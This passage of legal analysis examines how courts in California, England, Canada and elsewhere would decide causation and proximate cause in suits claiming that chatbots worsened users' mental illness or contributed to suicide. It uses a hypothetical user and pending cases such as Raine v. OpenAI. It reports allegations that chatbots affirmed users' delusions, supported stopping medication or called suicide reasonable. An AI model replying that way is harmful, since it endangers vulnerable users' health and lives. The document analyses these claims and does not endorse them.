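Complaints against chatbot developers, including Michael Lines's, routinely allege that the developer's wrong was a "substantial factor" in the injury. In most cases this is no easier to satisfy than the but-for test, although the phrase makes it sound easier.

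In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), the California Supreme Court told judges in all negligence cases to instruct juries on the substantial factor test instead of "proximate cause". Damechie Mitchell, who was 12 and could not swim, drowned on a lake outing with a friend's family after the friend pushed their paddleboard into deep water and it tipped over. The jury found the family careless but decided that its carelessness was not a proximate cause of the death. The justices thought the term had probably misled the jurors into looking for the cause nearest in time and place. They cited an experiment in which 23 percent of participants misunderstood it, some as "approximate cause" or "estimated cause".

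The court was mainly replacing a confusing instruction. It wrote that the new test "subsumes" the but-for test and produces the same result in the great majority of cases. Quoting a leading textbook, it said the new wording also helps in two troublesome situations other than independent causes. In one, a similar but not identical result would have followed without the defendant's act. In the other, the defendant clearly contributed to the result but only insignificantly, as when someone throws a lighted match into a forest fire.

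Some lawyers still read *Mitchell* as having abolished the but-for test, but the California Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2003 in *Viner v. Sweet*. Michael Viner and his wife had sold their stake in an audiobook company on worse terms than their lawyer had led them to believe. A jury awarded them $13.3 million for malpractice, although they had not tried to prove that a careful lawyer would have obtained better terms. The court held that they had to show that, without the malpractice, they would have either gotten a better deal or made no deal and been better off.

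The court's classification of causes in *Viner* matters to chatbot users. The Viners blamed their losses on the lawyer's negligence, the buyer's exploitation of it, the economic situation and "other factors". The court treated these as a combination because none would have caused the losses without the others, so it applied the but-for test. It reserved the two-fires exception for causes that operate independently and are each sufficient alone.

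Most accounts of how a chatbot worsens an illness resemble the Viners' losses more than the two fires. Replies that affirm a special mission would not make most people manic. If they made Maya manic, they did so because she already had bipolar disorder, and her lawyer argues that the disorder would have stayed in remission without them. On that theory, the replies and the illness caused the mania only in combination, so she has to prove that she would have stayed well without the wrongful replies. The court in the Viners' case also rejected the argument that proof was too hard to obtain, reasoning that difficulty of proof cannot justify liability for an injury that careful conduct would not have prevented.

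### The instructions jurors hear

Under California's standard instruction, a substantial factor is something that reasonable people would see as having helped to cause the harm, and its role must be more than remote or trivial. An optional final sentence provides that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. According to the Judicial Council of California, that sentence only makes explicit what the definition already contains, and omitting it can be an error.

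Developers will want the judge to read out that sentence, and claimants will want it omitted. In Raine, OpenAI can point to evidence that Adam had been suicidal for years. A judge would find it hard to refuse the instruction because Soule held that General Motors was entitled to a similar one.

Claimants will ask for the companion instruction on multiple causes, which contains the same rule as Yanez v. Plummer, that a second cause does not excuse the defendant. The Judicial Council of California quotes a 1999 decision, Logacz v. Limansky, which held that a judge was wrong to refuse such an instruction when there was substantial evidence that a death had several causes. The standard wording covers only negligence, so a judge must adapt it for a defective design claim.

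A jury may hear both instructions. They are consistent because Maya's disorder could have been a cause of the episode without being enough to produce it at that time.

The judge leaves out the but-for sentence when there are independent sufficient causes, and at least one appeal court has extended this to combinations like the three triggers. In Major v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco (2017), a case about carcinogens in cigarettes, the court held that multiple sufficient causes also exist when there are more than two causes and "partial combinations" of them are enough to cause the harm. This is close to the NESS test. A claimant with a mental illness could use it if an expert could testify that some combination including the replies would have been sufficient, and that another combination without them would have been too. This would be an odd argument for her lawyer to make, because the lawyer would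 be conceding that she would have become ill anyway.

The word "substantial" protects developers less than they might expect. Defendants have argued that their contribution was too small to count, even if the harm would not have happened without it. The California Supreme Court has called this a misuse of the test, since comparative fault already deals with small shares of responsibility, and it has said that a very minor force that does cause harm is a substantial factor. Suppose a psychiatrist testifies that Maya's disorder accounted for 95 percent of her risk that month and the chatbot's replies for 5 percent, but that she would not have become manic without the replies. The developer is a legal cause of the episode. How much it must pay, given that Maya was already fragile, is a separate question.

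### The asbestos exception

California's most generous causation rule to plaintiffs comes from the state supreme court's decision in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997). Charles Rutherford worked for 40 years at a naval shipyard, where he breathed asbestos dust from many manufacturers' products, and died of lung cancer. Nobody could tell whose fibers had started the cancer. The court held that a plaintiff need only show that exposure to the defendant's product was, in reasonable medical probability, a substantial factor in contributing to the *risk* of developing cancer. The jury assigned Owens-Illinois 1.2 percent of the fault, and the company was still liable.

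The evidence in chatbot cases does not support comparing each harmful conversation to a dose of asbestos, as a user's lawyer might. In *Rutherford*, a first jury had already found that asbestos caused the cancer, and experts on both sides agreed that the risk rose with the total dose. The only unproven point was which company's fibers were responsible. In a chatbot case, the parties usually dispute whether conversations caused the illness at all. The jury instruction that applies the rule, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims*, is for asbestos-related disease, and extending it to psychiatric illness would be a large step.

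Even in asbestos cases, the court refused to shift the burden of proof to the manufacturers. It contrasted them with Summers v. Tice (1948), in which two hunters had carelessly fired toward the claimant and he could not tell whose shot had hit him. Each hunter had to prove that he had not caused the injury, because otherwise both might have escaped liability. A chatbot developer's position is different when the only other possible cause is the user's illness, because the illness is nobody's fault.

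### Material contribution in England

English judges also start with the but-for test, and they have developed two exceptions that lawyers often confuse.

The first began with Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw (1956). A steel worker developed a lung disease from silica dust. Some of the dust came from hammers, and there was no known protection against it. Some came from grinders whose dust extractors his employer had failed to maintain. He could not show that he would have stayed healthy without that dust. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he only had to prove the grinders' dust had made a material contribution to his disease, meaning more than a negligible one.

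The second exception concerns contribution to the risk. In McGhee v National Coal Board (1972), a man who cleaned out brick kilns developed dermatitis. His employer had not provided showers, so he cycled home covered in dust. Doctors could say that the missing showers increased his risk, but not that a shower would probably have prevented the disease, and he still won. Later judges limited this rule strictly. In Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority (1988), a premature baby lost most of his sight, and a doctor's error with oxygen was one of five possible causes. The House of Lords held that increasing the risk was not enough when the error was only one of several different possible causes.

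Whether a psychiatric illness qualifies depends on whether its causes acted together. If experts think Maya's mania came from either the replies or a spontaneous relapse, her case resembles Wilsher and the exceptions do not help her. If they think the replies, the lost sleep and her disorder combined to cause it, her case is closer to Bonnington. Psychiatrists usually attribute the onset of a mood episode to a combination of causes.

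Bailey v Ministry of Defence (2008) shows how far the first exception can go. A hospital's poor care after an operation weakened a patient, as did an inflamed pancreas that was no one's fault. Two weeks later she was too weak to clear vomit from her airway, and she suffered brain damage. Nobody could say whether she would have avoided the injury if the hospital had not contributed to her weakness. The Court of Appeal held the hospital's operator liable. It explained that a claimant fails if the innocent cause would probably have produced the injury anyway, but succeeds if medical science cannot establish the probability either way and can establish that the negligence contributed more than negligibly.

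The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from Bermuda, reached a similar result in Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board (2016). A hospital's delay in treating appendicitis allowed sepsis to build up for at least two more hours, and the sepsis injured the patient's heart and lungs. The judges held that the delay had materially contributed to the injury. They also doubted that Bailey departed from the but-for test, because in their view the patient's total weakness had caused the harm and the hospital had to take her as it found her. English lawyers still argue about how much of the exception remains.

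Holmes v Poeton Holdings (2023) is the most useful decision for judging a chatbot claim. Mr. Holmes had worked with the solvent trichloroethylene and later developed Parkinson's disease. The Court of Appeal accepted that material contribution can apply to an indivisible disease, one that a person either has or does not have. It still overturned his victory because the scientific evidence did not establish general causation, meaning that the solvent can cause Parkinson's disease in people. Material contribution does not remove that requirement. Maya could meet it with the psychiatric research on stopping medication, but a claim that affirming replies alone cause mania might fail for the same reason as Mr. Holmes's.

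### Canada's narrower rule

Canadian judges used material contribution more freely before the Supreme Court of Canada restricted it in Clements v. Clements (2012). Joan Clements was a passenger on an overloaded motorcycle that her husband was driving too fast. A nail came out of the rear tire, the bike crashed, and she suffered a severe brain injury. A defense expert testified that the crash would probably have happened even at a lower speed and weight. The trial judge thought the science could not settle the question and found for her on the basis of material contribution.

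The majority ordered a new trial. It held that a claimant may rely on material contribution to risk only if two conditions hold. She must show that she would not have suffered the loss but for the negligence of two or more wrongdoers, each of whom may be responsible. She must also be unable, through no fault of her own, to show that any one of them was a but-for cause, because each can blame another. Clements had sued only her husband, so ordinary but-for causation applied.

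If the chatbot's developer is the only careless defendant, a Canadian user must meet the but-for test, however complicated her illness is, because the illness does not count as a second wrongdoer. Her best hope is that the judge will infer but-for causation under the robust and pragmatic approach.

The exception could apply if two parties were careless. Suppose Maya lived in Toronto and could prove that she would have stayed well if both the developer and her psychiatrist had taken reasonable care. If each could plausibly blame the episode on the other's carelessness alone, and the evidence could not settle the question, she might recover from both. A user who had confided the same delusions to two companies' chatbots could make a similar argument.

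### The lost chance of staying well

Maya could also get around the but-for test by redefining her loss. She could sue for the lost chance of avoiding the episode instead of for the episode itself, which she cannot prove the developer caused. If a careful chatbot would have given her a 45 percent chance of staying well, and the episode cost her $500,000, she would claim 45 percent of that, or $225,000.

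Several American states allow claims for a lost chance of a better outcome in medical cases. In Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative (1983), a late diagnosis reduced a lung cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 percent, and the Supreme Court of Washington let the case go to a jury. The patient would probably have died even with a timely diagnosis, so his family would have recovered nothing under the ordinary causation rule.

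California's appeal courts have refused to adopt the lost-chance theory. In Dumas v. Cooney (1991), another case of a late diagnosis of lung cancer, the court held that the theory would base liability on a possibility rather than a probability. It also worried about using statistics to decide an individual's fate and about the cost of expanding malpractice liability. The next year, in Bromme v. Pavitt, an appeal court held that a doctor's neglect could not count as a cause of a woman's death once her chance of survival had fallen to 50 percent or below. England's House of Lords also rejected a lost-chance claim in Gregg v Scott (2005), where a delay had cut a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 percent.

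The objection to California's rule is that it deters too little. A developer whose carelessness deprives each of 1,000 users of a 45 percent chance of staying well would cause about 450 episodes and might pay for none of them. The objection to the lost-chance rule is that it would compensate every ill user whose risk the developer had raised, including the many who would have relapsed anyway. The rule also requires a reliable estimate of each user's chances. Doctors have survival tables for lung cancer, but nobody has comparable data on how often people with bipolar disorder relapse after talking to carefully and carelessly designed chatbots. Courts that accept lost-chance claims have mostly confined them to medical malpractice, so a chatbot user's claim might fail even in those states.

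### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The closest thing to a trial test of these rules is a Los Angeles case against two social media companies. K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman whose lawyers called her Kaley, alleged that features such as endless scrolling and automatic video play had addicted her as a child and worsened her mental health. According to Huamani and Ortutay's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) gives her starting age on Instagram as 11. She testified that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance.

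Meta blamed her home life for her problems. Its lawyers and Google's pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. YouTube also disputed how much she had used the feature at issue, saying she had watched its short videos for an average of about one minute a day.

The companies had tried to end the case on causation before trial. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Kuhl agreed with Google that the causation issues were "undeniably complex" but concluded that this was a reason to leave them to a jury. K.G.M.'s testimony that social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression, together with an expert's opinion that the design features could cause such harm, was enough to create a dispute of fact. Judge Kuhl also refused to rule separately on 20 injuries, features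 and warnings that Meta had listed, because California procedure does not let a defendant dispose of only part of a claim before trial. For the same reason, a chatbot developer could not easily have the memory feature or late-night availability dismissed separately.

The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) contained seven questions about Meta and the same seven about YouTube. For Meta, the first was whether the company had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and the second was whether "Meta's negligence" was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. The next four concerned what Meta knew and whether it should have warned users, and the last was whether its failure to warn was a substantial factor. The jury answered yes to all fourteen questions.

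Michigan Public described the jury's task as deciding whether Kaley's compulsive use was a substantial factor in her struggles, but the question on the form was about the companies' negligence. Chatbot claimants also have to distinguish between using a service and the wrongful part of that service. Neither form included a question about whether she would have been just as ill without the negligence, so any but-for test reached the jurors only through the judge's instructions.

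On March 25, 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation over nine days, the jury awarded $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta responsible for 70 percent (about $4.2 million) and YouTube for 30 percent (about $1.8 million). These shares divide the damages between the two companies and do not measure how much of Kaley's illness came from her home. The long deliberations suggest that the jurors did not find the case easy, but nothing shows that causation was what delayed them.

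### After the verdict

Meta asked Judge Kuhl to throw out the verdict, arguing that K.G.M. was addicted to content other people had posted and not to the platform (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). She refused in June, and also denied Meta and Google a new trial. She wrote that there was substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design features "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). She had to decide only whether the jury could reasonably find causation, not whether she would have found it herself.

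Meta filed a notice of appeal in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube was also challenging the verdict by the middle of that month (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026). An appeal court could reverse on Section 230 or First Amendment grounds without discussing causation, and chatbot litigants would then learn little from the verdict about how the substantial factor test works.

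K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test case that helps the parties value similar suits, of which California's courts had more than 3,300 in June. The second Los Angeles bellwether, brought by two teenagers, ended before a jury heard it. Meta settled during jury selection, and Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reported on November 2 that Snap was also settling. The defendants chose to pay rather than risk another verdict, but a settlement may reflect legal costs and publicity as much as the strength of the evidence on causation.

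Two rulings before later trials bear on chatbot cases. In August, Judge Kuhl refused Meta judgment on other negligence claims because the plaintiffs' experts had offered enough evidence of causation for a jury, according to MLex's *Meta denied judgment against claims in California social media addiction case* (2026). In April, a Los Angeles judge had allowed the companies to use sensitive evidence of alternative causes, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). The parties had also disputed whether jurors should hear about domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Plaintiffs who claim that a chatbot worsened an illness should expect the defense to explore anything else that might have worsened it.

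### How a chatbot trial would differ

Because of Section 230, jurors in K.G.M.'s case had to ignore what she saw on the platforms, and her lawyers had to prove that scrolling and automatic play harmed her regardless of what she watched. In a chatbot case, the harmful words are the developer's own output, and jurors can consider them unless the First Amendment defense succeeds. That makes it easier to connect a reply supporting Maya's complaints about her medication to her stopping the medication than to connect an endless feed to a teenager's depression.

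The scientific evidence on chatbots is weaker than the evidence on social media. Judge Kuhl admitted 10 of the 11 experts the social media plaintiffs offered on causation, according to Law360, and those experts had more than a decade of research to draw on. Studies of chatbots and mental illness are recent and mostly lack comparison groups, so a judge could exclude an expert whose opinion went much beyond what they show.

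The order of events also differs. Kaley began using YouTube as a small child, so the companies could blame her home but could hardly say that a diagnosed illness came first. Maya was diagnosed years before she opened the app. But a child's depression over a decade has many possible sources, while Maya had been stable for four years and became manic within eight weeks. A log also records what the chatbot told her each night of those weeks.

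K.G.M.'s jury decided only negligence, because Judge Kuhl had dismissed the product liability claims, whereas chatbot claimants are still pursuing both.

### Maya under each rule

Suppose Maya lost sleep and stopped her medication for her own reasons, and the only wrong she can prove is that the chatbot affirmed her mission. The rules then give different results depending on what the experts can say.

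| Rule | She would probably have become manic then anyway (55%) | Experts cannot say, but the replies contributed more than trivially | Any two of three triggers were enough, and all three were present |
|---|---|---|---|
| NESS | Depends on whether the replies were part of a sufficient set | Not proved | Cause |
| California | Loses | Loses | May win, if the judge omits the but-for sentence |
| England | Loses | May win | Probably loses |
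| Canada | Loses | Loses, unless the judge infers but-for causation | Probably loses |
| Lost chance, where courts allow it | 45% of her loss, in principle | Nothing without an estimate of the chance | Nothing, because she had no chance to lose |

California and English law help claimants in different situations. An English judge may help a claimant when medical evidence cannot show what would have happened without the negligence but can show that the negligence contributed. A California judge in the same situation must rule for the developer. If the experts agree that the mania was overdetermined, the California rule from Major may help the claimant. Under the English rule from Bailey she would probably lose, since the lost sleep and missed medication would have made her ill anyway.

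Developers will try to put most claimants in the first column, which covers people with a severe illness that was already getting worse. No legal system in the table fully compensates them for an episode they would probably have had at the same time anyway. Maya's four stable years are her best evidence that she does not belong there. If a jury concludes from them that she would probably have stayed well without the replies, she satisfies the but-for test and wins under the ordinary rule in all three countries.

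## Proximate cause and suicide

Even if Maya proves that she would have stayed well without the chatbot's wrongful replies, she can still lose all or part of her claim. Courts do not make a wrongdoer pay for every consequence of a careless act, a limit lawyers call proximate cause. For example, if another patient in the hospital had talked Maya into a bad investment, she would not have lost the money without the replies that put her there, but nobody would expect the developer to repay it.

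Proximate cause matters most in the suits over a death. For much of the twentieth century, American judges generally held that suicide broke the causal chain, even if someone else's negligence had driven the person to it. Several courts have since dropped or narrowed that rule. California has only narrowed it, which could be a serious problem for families suing OpenAI there.

### Foreseeability and risk

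Most American courts ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law often guide courts, prefers a different test. Section 29 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In a well-known example, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because it might go off, not because it was heavy, so the hunter is not liable for the injured toe. A test of foreseeability alone could make the hunter liable, since children often drop heavy things.

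The two tests usually agree, but the Restatement's shows more clearly that the limit on liability depends on which wrong the claimant proves. Suppose the developer's only wrong was to leave out an age check, and Maya would not have signed up if there had been one because she dislikes showing companies her ID. The missing check is then a but-for cause of her mania. But age checks protect children and Maya is 34, so her illness is outside the risk and she loses. If the wrong was instead building a chatbot that encourages patients to abandon treatment, her illness is within the risk, because she abandoned treatment and relapsed.

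California jury instructions have not used the phrase "proximate cause" since Mitchell v. Gonzales replaced it. Judges consider foreseeability when they decide whether a duty exists. A defendant can plead that a later event was a superseding cause, but must prove it.

Under either test, the result can depend on how precisely the court describes the harm. In Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone (1983), a car hit a telephone booth beside a Los Angeles boulevard with Charles Bigbee inside. He said he saw the car coming, but the door jammed when he tried to get out. The companies responsible for the booth argued that they could not have foreseen such an accident, though a car had already struck an earlier booth at the same spot. The California Supreme Court left the question to a jury, holding that only the "general character of the event or harm" must be foreseeable.

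A chatbot developer with hundreds of millions of users can be almost certain that some will be suicidal and that some of those will get worse, but it cannot foresee that a given user will attempt suicide on a particular night. Bigbee favors describing the foreseeable harm in the broader way. With so many users, however, nearly any harm is foreseeable under that description, so foreseeability alone hardly limits liability. The Restatement's test limits it more, because the claimant still has to connect her injury to the reason the conduct was careless.

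### The old rule in California

In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had threatened and humiliated him in front of friends and business associates until he became mentally disturbed and killed himself. The defendants argued that suicide always breaks the causal chain, a question no California appeal court had decided. Justice Duniway suspected that the older cases rested on English criminal law, which had treated suicide as a felony. Suicide had never been a crime in California, so the court considered itself free to set its own rules.

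For negligence, the court kept part of the old rule. If the defendant's carelessness leaves a person able to understand the act and to refrain from it, the suicide is an independent intervening force and the defendant is not liable for the death. If the carelessness causes a mental illness that results in an uncontrollable impulse, the defendant may be liable. Some courts had allowed liability only if the person did not know what he was doing. Duniway thought this too narrow in light of what psychiatrists had learned since.

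The later case *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co.* (1978) shows how a family can meet the test. Jerry LeFlore, a roofer, fell more than 30 feet from a roof without railings, lost the use of his legs, and died by suicide about 17 months later. A psychiatrist testified that he had made a "conscious choice", so the contractor argued that the act was voluntary. Justice Elkington held that the jury could still find an uncontrollable impulse, and that it made no difference whether the judge called LeFlore's state a mental illness or a mental condition.

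The families suing over chatbots have a harder case to prove. LeFlore had no known psychiatric problems before his fall, so no one could attribute the impulse to an earlier illness. If a user was already suicidal, his family would have to show that the chatbot's replies turned thoughts he could resist into an impulse he could not. Neither Tate nor Grant dealt with that situation. If months of messages show weeks of planning, OpenAI could cite the planning as evidence that the user was deliberating, and the family could cite it as evidence that he was losing control.

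### Exceptions to the California rule

A hospital that carelessly fails to guard a suicidal patient cannot escape liability by arguing that the patient acted voluntarily. The House of Lords explained why in Reeves v Commissioner of Police (1999), in which a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in his cell. A duty to prevent suicide would mean nothing if the suicide itself ended liability.

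Duniway wrote that such a duty can come from a statute or from a special relationship. After Nally, a chatbot user would struggle to establish a special relationship. A statute looks more promising, because a family could argue that SB 243 created a duty aimed at preventing suicide when it required a suicide protocol. That argument is untested, and the law came too late for most of the current suits.

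A defendant who intended to cause serious distress is liable for a suicide if the distress was a substantial factor in it, even if the person could have held back and no one could have foreseen the death. This exception for intentional wrongs is unlikely to reach a software company, because deliberately releasing a chatbot is not the same as intending to harm a user. Justice Croskey drew this distinction about a record in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), the Ozzy Osbourne case, when the parents relied on the exception.

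Croskey also held that California's law against aiding or encouraging suicide requires a specific intent that the person die and direct participation in bringing about the death. The four families who invoke that law will have to show that OpenAI had this intent, or persuade a judge that a model's output can satisfy the intent requirement.

Tate expressly left open whether a truly voluntary suicide relieves a negligent defendant of liability when it was a reasonably foreseeable result of the negligence. The court noted that a third party's foreseeable act usually does not relieve the defendant. The suicide of a user who had repeatedly told a chatbot he was considering it would raise the open question directly. Tate also dealt only with intentional and negligent wrongs, so a judge would have to decide whether its limit on liability for suicide applies to claims over a defective product.

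### Courts that treat suicide like other causes

John Wickersham crashed his Ford Escape and suffered facial injuries that left him in severe pain. He died by suicide about 18 months later. His widow claimed that a defective airbag system had made the injuries worse, and according to the Products Liability Law Reporter, a jury awarded her $4.65 million. On appeal, a federal court asked South Carolina's highest court whether state law had an "uncontrollable impulse" exception to the suicide rule. It also asked whether the widow had to show that the suicide itself was foreseeable, or only the impulse or any injury.

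In *Wickersham v. Ford Motor Company* (2020), Justice Few replied that South Carolina had no general suicide rule and so needed no exception. The judge first decides whether the suicide itself was unforeseeable as a matter of law. If the judge does not find it unforeseeable, the jury decides whether it was foreseeable and whether the defendant's wrongful act caused it in fact.

This may help families less than they hope. In each of the earlier South Carolina decisions that Few cited, the judges found the suicide unforeseeable and the family lost at the first step. He also called proof of factual cause "a difficult burden". Mrs. Wickersham had to show that the airbag worsened the injuries, that this caused pain her husband would not otherwise have had, and that the pain produced an uncontrollable impulse. The impulse therefore still matters in South Carolina, as part of factual cause. When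 the case returned to the federal trial judge, he refused Ford's request to overturn the verdict.

English judges reached a more generous result in *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd* (2008). Malfunctioning machinery struck Thomas Corr on the head at work in 1996. He developed post-traumatic stress and then depression, and died by suicide six years later, at 37. His employer admitted it had been careless but denied liability for the death. According to Thompsons' note on the case, the High Court accepted that depression was a foreseeable result of the accident but held that suicide was not.

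The House of Lords found for his widow. According to the summary on i-law, a legal database, the court reasoned that a wrongdoer who can foresee some damage need not foresee its precise form, and that suicide was not so unusual a result of severe depression that the employer could not have expected it. Lord Bingham accepted that Corr was not legally insane, but the suicide was not a "voluntary, informed decision" because an illness that the employer had caused impaired his judgment. The English test is therefore impaired choice, which is easier to satisfy than California's test of uncontrollable impulse.

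The Washington litigation is the closest to the chatbot suits. Four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide using a chemical they had bought on Amazon. Their families allege that Amazon kept selling it for years after parents had reported deaths, that its recommendation algorithm suggested other products that would help a buyer die by suicide, and that it deleted customer reviews that mentioned the danger. The law firm Dechert (2024) reported that a federal judge ruled for Amazon in a similar suit, McCarthy, reasoning that a warning would not have saved the buyers because they knew the product was dangerous. In the Washington suits, the trial court refused to dismiss the families' claims, but the state's Court of Appeals reversed, relying on a 1930 case about a man who took his life after a taxi hit him.

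On February 19, 2026, the Washington Supreme Court reinstated the claims in *Scott v. Amazon.com* (Whitener, 2026). It held that suicide is not, as a matter of law, a superseding cause that bars these families' claims, and that a jury must decide whether the suicides were a foreseeable result of the sales. The court distinguished the 1930 case without overruling it, drawing on a 1971 case against a hospital in which the suicide risk was known before the careless act. The families allege that Amazon also knew of the risk beforehand.

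All the justices agreed on the result, but some would have gone further. Justice Mungia would have overruled the old cases, reasoning that a person in unbearable pain acts under duress and not voluntarily. Justice Gordon McCloud thought it was a mistake to replace one blanket rule with another and would have left the question to the jury in each case.

The court ruled before hearing any evidence, so no court has found that Amazon caused the deaths, and the company can still raise its defenses. Courthouse News reported that Amazon disagreed with the decision and that the Ninth Circuit had been waiting for it before ruling on a similar case. It matters for chatbot claimants that the families alleged only that Amazon knew vulnerable people were buying the product for suicide, not that it knew these four were suicidal. A chatbot developer, by contrast, may have received hundreds of messages from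 the user who died.

The table compares the rules that apply when a developer's carelessness caused a user's severe depression but the user, on the evidence, could still have resisted the urge to commit suicide.

| Court | Rule for negligence | Likely result for the family |
|---|---|---|
| California | Suicide supersedes unless there was an uncontrollable impulse or a special duty | Loses, unless a court resolves Tate's open question in its favor |
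| South Carolina | Judge screens for foreseeability; jury decides the rest | Uncertain, because the jury must also consider whether there was an uncontrollable impulse |
| Washington | No automatic bar, at least where the defendant allegedly knew of the risk | Goes to a jury |
| England | Suicide is a foreseeable result of severe depression | Probably wins if the depression impaired the user's judgment |

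### Songs, games and films

In all of these cases except Tate, the defendant had caused a physical injury or sold a physical thing. Developers will argue that words are different, and they can cite a line of decisions. Many rest on the First Amendment, including several collected by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy about children who hurt themselves copying television stunts. Three others also considered whether the harm was foreseeable.

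In McCollum, a California case, a 19-year-old killed himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne songs that were years old. The court contrasted the songs with the live radio contest in Weirum, in which the station urged listeners on as they drove. Osbourne's records involved no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". The court also required a very high degree of foreseeability before imposing a duty to protect troubled listeners, because such a duty would severely restrict artists.

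In *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* (1990), Sheila Watters claimed that the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons had so dominated the mind of her son, Johnny Burnett, that it drove him to suicide. Judge Nelson, of the federal appeals court for Kentucky, ruled for the publisher. The materials did not mention suicide, more than a million copies were in circulation, and the publisher could not have checked every player's mental condition. Even Johnny's mother had not foreseen his death. Nelson also held that the suicide was a superseding cause. He recognized exceptions for people who are delirious or insane and for people in the custody of someone who knows they are suicidal, but nobody had known that Johnny was suicidal.

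The same court went further in a suit over a 1997 school shooting, in which Michael Carneal, 14, killed three students at his Kentucky high school. Their parents sued the makers of the video games he played, a film he owned and websites he visited. In *James v. Meow Media, Inc.*, Judge Boggs (2002) accepted that mental health experts could plausibly explain how such material affects an unstable and impressionable boy. He still found Carneal's reaction "too idiosyncratic" for the companies to have anticipated, because millions of people shot at characters on a screen and at most a handful went on to shoot classmates. Carneal also harmed other people, which is a step further removed from the product than a user harming himself.

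In each of these cases, the company released the same material to everyone and learned nothing about the person who reacted badly to it. A chatbot composes each reply for one person, in response to what that person has just written, and can change course in the next message. Croskey found this kind of interaction missing from a record, but it is how a chatbot ordinarily works. Nelson's point that a company cannot check every player is also much weaker when a user has typed his diagnosis or his plans into the chat.

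Still, if a user says nothing about his distress, the developer is in much the same position as the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons. A court would also have to decide whether a company knows the contents of messages that its system received but no employee read. The flags in Adam Raine's case would be better evidence of knowledge than the messages alone, because the company had built a system to pick out such messages.

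### Commonwealth v. Carter

A Massachusetts criminal court has held that one person's words caused another's suicide. Conrad Roy, 18, had a history of depression and had attempted suicide before. HPY Law's *Can Text Messages Or An Airbag Cause A Suicide?* recounts that after his death in 2014, police found many texts in which his girlfriend, 17-year-old Michelle Carter, encouraged him to kill himself. Prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter, and a judge convicted her in 2017 after a trial without a jury.

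The judge found that prosecutors had not proved that Carter's texts encouraging Roy in the preceding weeks caused his death, because Roy had taken significant steps of his own toward it. He convicted her over a telephone call on the last evening. Roy had become frightened and broken off the attempt, and Carter told him to go back to it and then did nothing to get help. The judge reasoned that Roy had broken his own chain of "self-causation" by stopping. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019 and rejected a free speech defense.

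The judge reached that conclusion beyond reasonable doubt, and Roy's earlier illness did not prevent it. But the decision helps some chatbot claimants far more than others. Both the Raines and the Shamblins complain about messages from the last hours of their sons' lives. If a log showed that a user had drawn back and that a reply urged him on, the parallel with Carter's case would be close. A claim based on months of gloomy or flattering conversation looks more like one based on the texts that the judge found insufficient. Carter also knew exactly what Roy was doing as she spoke to him, whereas a developer can know this about a user only through its system.

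### Products that only make harm possible

A developer could also rely on Modisette v. Apple (2018), a California appeal court decision. In 2014, a driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling service, on a Texas highway crashed into the Modisette family's car and killed their five-year-old daughter. Apple had patented a way of locking a phone while its user is driving, but had not built it into the iPhone. The court held that Apple owed the family no duty and that its design was not a proximate cause of the crash, because the iPhone had only made it possible for the driver to behave carelessly.

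The comparison with Modisette is strongest when the alleged wrong is a missing restriction, such as a limit on session length. A chatbot without one lets a person talk all night, much as the iPhone let a person make a video call while driving. The comparison is weaker when the claim concerns what the chatbot wrote. Nothing on the iPhone urged the driver to look at the screen, while the chatbots in these suits allegedly told users that their delusions were true or that suicide was reasonable. Claimants who emphasize the missing restriction to avoid a free speech defense therefore make their cases more like Modisette.

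### Unpredictable replies

Developers can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular reply, since a language model can answer the same message differently each time and no employee writes or approves the words. That is true, but under Bigbee only the general character of the harm must be foreseeable, and developers can measure that. OpenAI published the rates at which its models give undesirable replies to users who show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a small share of replies will be dangerous, it does not need to know which ones for the harm to be foreseeable. The unpredictability may count against the company, because a careful company would take more precautions with a system whose output it cannot predict.

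Courts judge foreseeability as of the time of the wrong. OpenAI published its rates in October 2025, after most of the conversations in the current suits. If the wrong was the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the claimant has to rely on what the company could have known by then. In March 2023, Belgian newspapers reported that a widow blamed a chatbot for her husband's suicide. That August, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial suggesting that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. These gave some warning, but one news story and one editorial are weak evidence compared with the complaints that Amazon allegedly received for years. A claimant has a much easier argument if she can base her case on a later failure, such as not changing the model after reports of harm had accumulated.

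### Maya's decision to stop her medication

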